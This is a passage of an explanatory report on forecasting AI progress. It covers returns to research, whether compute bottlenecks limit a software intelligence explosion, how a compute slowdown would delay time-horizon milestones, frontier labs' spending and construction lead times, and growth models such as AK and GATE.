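where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the percentage by which research speeds up when effort rises by 1%. It is usually below 1 because of duplicated effort. The exponent 1−β is the effect of past progress on new progress. If β is zero, constant effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year.

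Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k · R^λ · A^(−β). This stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, which happens when λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. On such a steady path,

returns to research = λ/β = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort.

Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

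Suppose λ and β are both 0.7, so that returns to research are 1. Doubling effort makes research 1.6 times as fast. But once efficiency is twice what it would otherwise have been, ideas are 1.6 times as hard to find, and growth returns to its old rate. A one-time increase in research compute therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, but leaves efficiency permanently higher.

Returns of 1 are also the threshold for a software intelligence explosion in the simplest case. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates such a case, in which AI does all the research, cognitive labour doubles each time software efficiency doubles, and experimental compute stays constant. If returns exceed 1, the doubled labour is more than the next doubling of efficiency needs, so progress accelerates. If returns are below 1, progress slows.

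Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.3 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

### What counts as research effort

Research effort combines human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as the average growth of these inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending.

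The weights rest on the assumption that companies minimise costs. If the last dollar spent on chips advanced research more than the last dollar spent on salaries, a company would move money from salaries to chips until both advanced it equally. At that point, if compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute adds two-thirds of a percent to research effort. The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles effort, but this is only a convention, because λ captures any losses from working in parallel.

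Compute's share of the research budget is uncertain. Experiments and related work took about 90% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, and a similar proportion for the open OLMo 3 models, but the calculation requires shares of the whole research budget, including payroll. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves roughly two-thirds for compute. No company publishes the share spent on inference for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

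With a compute share of two-thirds and a λ of 0.7, the default in Davidson's compute-centric model, the elasticity of the pace of research to compute would be about 0.47, so ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast. This gives some indirect support to Gan's assumed value of one half, although Gan's figure also covers training. Douglas and Verstyuk got 0.2 by similar reasoning because they looked at research organisations in general, which spend a much larger share of their money on people.

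Counting compute as an input also lowers the estimated returns to research. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and staff is the only input, returns are about 1.3. Tadepalli reports an alternative in which compute has a two-thirds weight and grows 3.7-fold a year. Returns then fall to about 0.95, just below the threshold.

If companies don't minimise costs, their spending shares show only what managers believe each input is worth. Managers may be wrong, or unable to act on their beliefs. For example, a fast-growing company may not find good researchers as quickly as it can rent chips. Suppose an extra researcher is worth twice their cost, while extra compute is worth exactly its price. With the same split of one-third on researchers and two-thirds on compute, the true elasticity to compute would be 0.5 instead of 0.67.

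Even accurate spending shares can be used to predict only the effects of small changes. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar rule for research in any field, that the elasticity of progress with respect to machine productivity equals machines' share of research spending. In this model, research consists of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, their share of spending falls and further improvement adds less to progress. Their share rises again when they take over more tasks. Today's shares are therefore a poor guide to research with a thousand times as much AI labour.

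### Can researchers replace experiments?

For changes that large, a forecaster needs the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute eventually limits how fast research can go.

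*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate for leading AI companies. It uses data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. It measures the compute input in two ways.

In the first estimate, the input is simply research compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of costs rose. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

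In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

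The two answers have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion once AI can replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs returns to research above 1, as in the simple case. If σ equals 1, the threshold is 1 divided by labour's weight in research, so a weight of one-third requires returns above 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion needs β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion by themselves.

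The data are too weak to show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the first estimate as long as it stayed constant. But the second regression includes training compute as a control, and research compute is by assumption the same series divided by three. The control therefore accounts for all the variation in research compute, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative wages. The excellent fit (R² = 0.98) is partly a product of this assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because it effectively holds the number of large experiments constant.

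The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. It stays above 2 with data from DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, but falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onward. With a different calculation of compute prices it is 0.89, just inside the range that indicates complements.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson argued against a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. The table below applies the formula behind that estimate to AI research, with compute fixed and labour and compute given equal weight at the start.

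| σ | Research effort with 2× labour | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (close to manufacturing) | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. With the manufacturing figure, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. He thinks they could exceed that limit by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. He prefers a range for σ of 0.83 to 1, in which compute does little to limit an explosion in its early stages but may limit it later.

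He also doubts that the manufacturing data apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows too.

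That last argument fails if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have hidden the effect. Small experiments will also be a worse substitute for large ones than he hopes if the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only in large runs.

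AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but still thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If those figures were upper limits, they would correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.8, just below Davidson's range. Davidson's own estimate leaves plenty of room for a bottleneck, since he gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

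### Experiments on research itself

Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, describe the most direct experiment, in which a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the main problem with historical data, which is that companies chose labour and compute together while methods and prices were changing.

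Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents to replace some of the human labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling the inputs may not be enough to measure σ. In the table above, twice the labour raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could judge a difference that small, and a trial would need many teams to detect it. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 1.8 or 4.6 for the same two values of σ, a difference that a much smaller trial could detect. AI agents make a tenfold increase in labour affordable, but the result would then depend on how good the agents were. The survey questions are more useful for measuring the short-run elasticity to compute, and the answer for doubling both inputs would give an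 estimate of λ.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI models. In their calibration, progress accelerates by itself if

returns to research × rise in effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1.

They set returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope of the index against training compute, which assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. Raising the index by one point then requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and therefore about 15% more research effort. If a one-point improvement in the model adds at least that much research effort, the process sustains itself.

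They compare the threshold with a rough estimate of the productivity gain per point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

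That 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one part of research effort. But the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones, since AI's usefulness in research seems to be rising quickly.

A different calculation also points to a lower figure. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues derive from trade-offs between training and inference suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the rise in effort per point. For that rise to reach 15%, inference would have to take at least half of the research budget, and even a 9% rise would require nearly 30% of it. But the trade-offs date from 2023 and come from other tasks, so they may undervalue better models.

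The threshold also depends on disputed inputs. Comparisons within model families gave about 4 index points per log unit of compute instead of 6.5, and Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing these figures while keeping growth in effort at threefold gives the following thresholds.

| Index points per log unit of compute | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Rise in effort needed per point |
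|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3-fold | 15% |
| 4 | 3-fold | 25% |
| 6.5 | 10-fold | 7% |
| 4 | 10-fold | 12% |

In one of the four cases, the estimated 9% is already enough to reach the threshold, so the calibration can't establish that AI progress is safely below it. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

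The calculation counts experimental compute as effort but leaves out one effect of inference compute. Better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an appendix and show that the two loops together could be enough even if the main loop alone were not. They think the added loop is weak at present, but their evidence comes from one narrow task, the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents stopped finding much after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

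### Capability and efficiency

The model proposed by Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, centres on inference compute. It starts from the premise that many weak researchers should not be treated as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

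The model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans delay the rest, however many AI researchers there are. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

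For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of annual growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of staff growth (about 2.4-fold) and gets returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work lies in tasks of each length. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of time horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to humans. After adjusting for how easily AI work can replace human work, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. The 60% figure is based on only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would reduce it to about 30% and the returns to about 1.4.

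Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges chosen.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's central rate is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest estimate includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. If that estimate were correct, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and no plausible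 change to the other inputs would produce an explosion.

The model leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so it tests only whether AI could supply enough research labour. A shortage of experiments could still prevent an explosion, even in the simulations where both conditions hold. If effort includes experimental compute and grows about 3.2-fold a year, as in the alternative measure above, the central estimate of efficiency returns also falls, from 1.07 to 0.8. Tadepalli uses that growth rate only as the top of the range for effort growth.

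### Naam's lower estimate

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger.

Most of this gap could come from different views of how much AI now helps with research. If Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs are kept the same, Naam's range would mean that each index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. AI would then have raised effort about 1.3- to 1.6-fold since early 2025, rather than fourfold. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

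Naam emphasises how little research AI completes alone. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, models succeeded without human help 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting index scores implies an 80% time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. Anthropic reports that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of its research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

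These figures are better evidence about full automation than about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. OpenAI's horizon for July was close to its average for the first seven months of 2026, which suggests slow progress towards autonomy, unless researchers were giving better models harder tasks.

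## What happens to a forecast if compute growth slows?

If AI can't yet sustain its own acceleration, further progress depends heavily on how fast developers add compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues reduce this dependence to a simple rule: if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon. The rule depends on both their estimate of the returns to training compute and the assumption that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

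### A model in which only compute matters

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Y is time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The first equation makes time horizon a function of effective compute. The second is the research equation from the previous section, with experimental compute as the only form of research effort.

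The first equation leads to the growth relation used earlier,

g_Y = ε (g_C + g_A),

where g stands for a logarithmic growth rate and ε for the elasticity of time horizon to training compute. On a steady path, the second equation gives g_A = (λ/β) g_E. If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g.

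Growth in time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute, provided the multiplier ε(1 + λ/β) stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates up to 2025, and their comparison of Llama and Qwen models is roughly consistent with this. This inference depends on λ/β having been constant too. If the returns to training compute had been falling while research became more productive, the historical trends could have looked just as steady.

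OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which puts the multiplier close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues' separate figures of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β would give a reasonably close value of 0.89.

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, and this premise rules out a software intelligence explosion. If experimental compute is fixed and ideas get harder to find (β above zero), each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes longer than the last, however capable AI becomes. Whitfill and colleagues accept that the premise is contestable, but adopt it because they find it plausible and it simplifies the result. They say the model would stop applying if such an explosion began.

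### A worked example

Suppose compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows about 2.1-fold a year (the square root of 4.5), and time horizon doubles every 14 months. A task length four doublings away would then take 56 months to reach instead of 28.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute slows. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45%, so the horizon doubles about every 13 months. With staff growth of 2.3-fold a year, the figure used in one of the estimates of returns to research, the same formula gives a doubling time of just under 12 months. Hiring would probably slow too, because the same investment pays for researchers and chips, and that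 would bring the doubling time back towards 14 months.

The rule describes the growth rate once it has settled, and Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time this takes. They estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a longer lag. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter would expect progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, partly because developers take time to learn how to use much larger training runs. The commenter also guesses that if all growth in compute and staff stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The model's second equation gives about 16 months, if efficiency had been tripling each year and β were 0.7. Such a lag would bring the projected dates forward a little, mostly for milestones due soon after the slowdown.

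### OpenAI's own projection

To apply the rule, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past research and development compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. For compute spending up to 2030, they used OpenAI's own projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute growth stays near its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

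Under this projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. They reach the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than under the trend, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability only about two years later.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require fall after the slowdown. If n doublings remain when compute growth slows, the delay is n times the increase in the doubling time. A working month is about four working weeks, so moving the milestone from a one-week to a one-month time horizon adds two doublings, and the delay rises from two years to four. Each doubling after the slowdown therefore takes about a year longer than before, or about 19 months. With a multiplier near 1, this corresponds to compute growing about 1.5-fold a year. The 80% time horizon is shorter than the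 50% one at any given date, so it has more doublings left to reach a given milestone when the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version in which the elasticity declines as compute grows, using the curve that best fitted the Llama and Qwen data. The delay for one-week tasks then rises from two years to seven. With declining returns, reaching a given time horizon takes more compute, and developers have to add most of the extra after growth has slowed. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are declining, and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

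The five extra years depend on evidence that Whitfill and colleagues call weak. A declining elasticity would also tend to slow the growth of time horizon even if compute grew steadily, and that growth did not slow up to 2025. The version with declining elasticity is more useful for showing how sensitive the forecast is to this assumption than as a central forecast.

### How fast is compute growing?

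Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the remaining 1.7-fold. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

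Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by using a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the industry's. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to dramatically accelerate economic growth.

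The table applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule to three growth rates, with a multiplier of 1. The last column starts from a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Yearly growth of compute | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time of time horizon | Time to reach one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | OpenAI's approximate past trend | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | Recent growth in chip sales | 9 months | 2.9 years |
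| 1.5-fold | Better chips with flat spending | 21 months | 6.5 years |

If compute grew at the pace of chip sales, the forecast capabilities would be delayed only modestly. A much longer delay would require spending to stop rising, or nearly stop.

### Money, power and lead times

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that spending will stop rising at the end of the decade unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. When Nesov wrote it in 2025, the cost of the largest training systems was growing about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen without much more capable AI. Once funding stops increasing, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve, which he put at 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold before. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase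 he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

A commenter replied that chip designers would have to cut their profit margins if investment slowed, and that chip production would keep expanding. The commenter's central estimate was 1.56-fold growth a year. Nesov answered that lower margins are a one-time gain, worth at most 2.8 of the 22 years. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because even 1.56-fold growth would give a doubling time of about 19 months under Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

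Some signs of financial strain are already visible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, raise new equity or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

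Electrical power has to grow as well. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025, down from threefold a year over the previous two years. With more efficient chips, computing power would grow faster than electrical capacity. A data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build.

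*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that construction times will slow investment even if money is available. It projects that investors will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns on each step before paying for the next. Larger steps require kinds of construction that take longer.

| How a developer gets more compute | Approximate investment | Lead time |
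|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

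The five-year delay depends on Epoch AI's assumption that delays accumulate from one investment to the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the cluster by only about two years. Letting the delays accumulate would be reasonable if investors wait for results before committing to the next step, but they could start the next data centre before the last one has paid off. Better benchmarks might also let them judge a model's economic value before its release. Construction can be faster too. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Epoch AI acknowledges these possibilities and accepts that the effect could be much smaller.

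Even if growth in total compute slows, developers can keep training compute growing quickly for a while by cutting the share that goes to experiments. Suppose total research and development compute grows 2.2-fold a year and final training starts with a tenth of it. Training compute could then grow fivefold a year for two years, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years. By the end of the second year, training would take just over half of the total, and experimental compute would have grown only about 1.4-fold that year. A third year of fivefold growth would require more compute than the developer had.

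### Where spending has departed from the projections

So far, spending has grown faster than in Epoch AI's lead-time calculation. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

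In Whitfill and colleagues' path, compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028, so rapid growth in 2026 doesn't contradict it. But growth has been faster than the historical trend they extend. Spending that triples while chips improve 1.5-fold implies about 4.5 times as much compute, compared with 3.3 times on the old trend. Two years at the higher rate would leave OpenAI with almost twice as much compute when the slowdown begins as the old trend would. Under the model, later milestones would then arrive about a year and a half sooner.

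That adjustment may be too generous because the model counts only research and development compute, and serving customers has taken a growing share of the total. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2025 was only about 1.8 times its 2024 spending, which implies about 2.7 times as much compute. The figures for 2026 would imply a sharp acceleration in research and development compute if the even split between research and customers held, but a much smaller one if most of the new compute went to customers.

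The forecast also depends on which company's compute is used. Whitfill and colleagues project from OpenAI's compute because the most data was available for that company. Anthropic's spending is growing faster and is already close to $40 billion a year, so a slowdown at OpenAI would not necessarily mean a slowdown at the leading developer.

### Can AI labour replace compute growth?

The main objection to the model is that AI is starting to do research itself. Adding human staff changes the result little because companies can't hire fast enough to offset a large fall in compute growth, but AI labour could grow much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

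Whitfill and colleagues' appendix can be extended to this case. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and the amount of labour is proportional to inference compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If all uses of compute grow at the same rate g, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of

g_A = (λ/β) g / (1 − α λ/β),

where α is the weight of labour in research effort. If α λ/β is above 1, there is no steady rate, and progress accelerates even with fixed compute. This is the software intelligence explosion that the original premise ruled out. Below 1, progress remains proportional to compute growth, but the multiplier is larger because better algorithms supply more labour.

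With the appendix's values of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, α λ/β is about 0.64. Halving compute growth from 4.5-fold a year would give a doubling time of about six months, slightly shorter than the historical seven. With α at one-third, closer to the spending shares in the previous section, the doubling time would be about ten months. AI labour could therefore make up for all of the slowdown or only part of it, depending on α, which researchers have not measured well. Both estimates assume that AI can do every part of the research, which current models can't, and that labour can substitute for experiments to a moderate degree.

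METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, models the period before full automation. In the model, research effort comes from compute and human labour on the tasks AI can't yet do. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so automating 99% of the work multiplies the labour on each remaining task 100-fold. The share of automated tasks rises with effective compute along an S-curve that never reaches 100%.

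Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and that growth then declines gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Despite that slowdown, the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, moves the median only to 2034. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

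Most of the acceleration in this model comes from compute, so the result doesn't show that AI labour makes compute growth unnecessary. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, the pace of research rises as about the 0.2 power of labour and the 0.7 power of compute. A 100-fold increase in labour per task makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. Compute grows nearly 200-fold between the start of 2026 and mid-2032, which makes research about 40 times as fast. The forecast still holds mainly because the slowdown begins late and compute still roughly doubles each year in the early 2030s. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year in 2028, AI labour as Kwa models it would make up for little of the loss.

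A compute slowdown would cause less delay in Gan's model of the period after AI has automated coding than under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, because in Gan's model more capable AI makes research more productive at any level of compute. In the baseline, compute doubles every six months and the takeoff lasts about 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and only about three on the second. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, with the same starting pace of research, the takeoff would last about 22 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the same progress would take twice as long. Gan's result depends on the assumed tenfold gain from better models.

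## Why do some growth models let output rise in step with capital?

Projections of a compute slowdown assume that investors will eventually stop raising their spending. Investors would have less reason to stop if AI increased economic output enough to pay for its own expansion. AI's ability to do so depends on how much output each additional unit of capital adds. In standard growth models, this gain shrinks as capital accumulates, but in some models of an automated economy, output grows in proportion to capital.

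### Capital with and without more workers

Economists usually start from the Cobb–Douglas production function,

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (such as machines, buildings and chips), L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α is the elasticity of output to capital, typically about a third. Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone does much less. With α at 0.35:

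| Increase in capital | Output if labour is fixed | Output if labour grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.27-fold | 2-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 100-fold | 5-fold | 100-fold |

As machines accumulate and the workforce stays fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, but wear and tear still grows in proportion to the stock of machines. If people invest a constant share of output, that investment eventually only replaces what wears out, and growth stops unless productivity or the workforce rises.

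Setting α to 1 removes labour from the formula and leaves Y = A · K, known as the AK model. Doubling capital then doubles output. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate sA − δ, however large it becomes.

The assumption that output rises in step with capital poorly describes an economy in which people have to run the machines. It becomes more plausible if machines can do all the work, because the economy can then build more labour. A company that doubles its factories can also double its robots and the chips that run its AI workers, so the last column of the table applies.

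Constant returns don't guarantee fast growth, though. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) puts world output at about $110 trillion a year, the capital stock at $450 trillion, saving at 27% of output and depreciation at 6.5% a year. With those numbers, the AK formula gives growth of only about 0.1% a year. Growth of 30% a year at the same saving rate would require capital to be about 5.5 times as productive as now. Very fast growth therefore also requires AI and robots to pay for themselves much sooner than ordinary capital does, or people to save much more.

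### How GATE connects compute to output

GATE is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. It starts with diminishing returns to capital and moves towards AK behaviour as AI takes over more tasks. Each year the model goes through the same loop:

- **Investment buys compute.** A dollar initially buys chips that perform about 10^18 FLOP a year. Costs rise steeply if the stock of chips expands quickly, and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Spending on research also improves chips and algorithms, with each improvement harder to find than the last.
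- **Effective compute automates tasks.** The share of tasks AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective training compute. By default the rise begins at about 10^30.5 FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase automates about another 15% of all tasks. Extra inference compute can substitute for some training compute.
- **The remaining compute runs AI workers.** Matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 effective FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest.
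- **AI and human workers produce output.** The model combines the work done on all tasks into one labour input, then combines that with ordinary capital in a Cobb–Douglas function.
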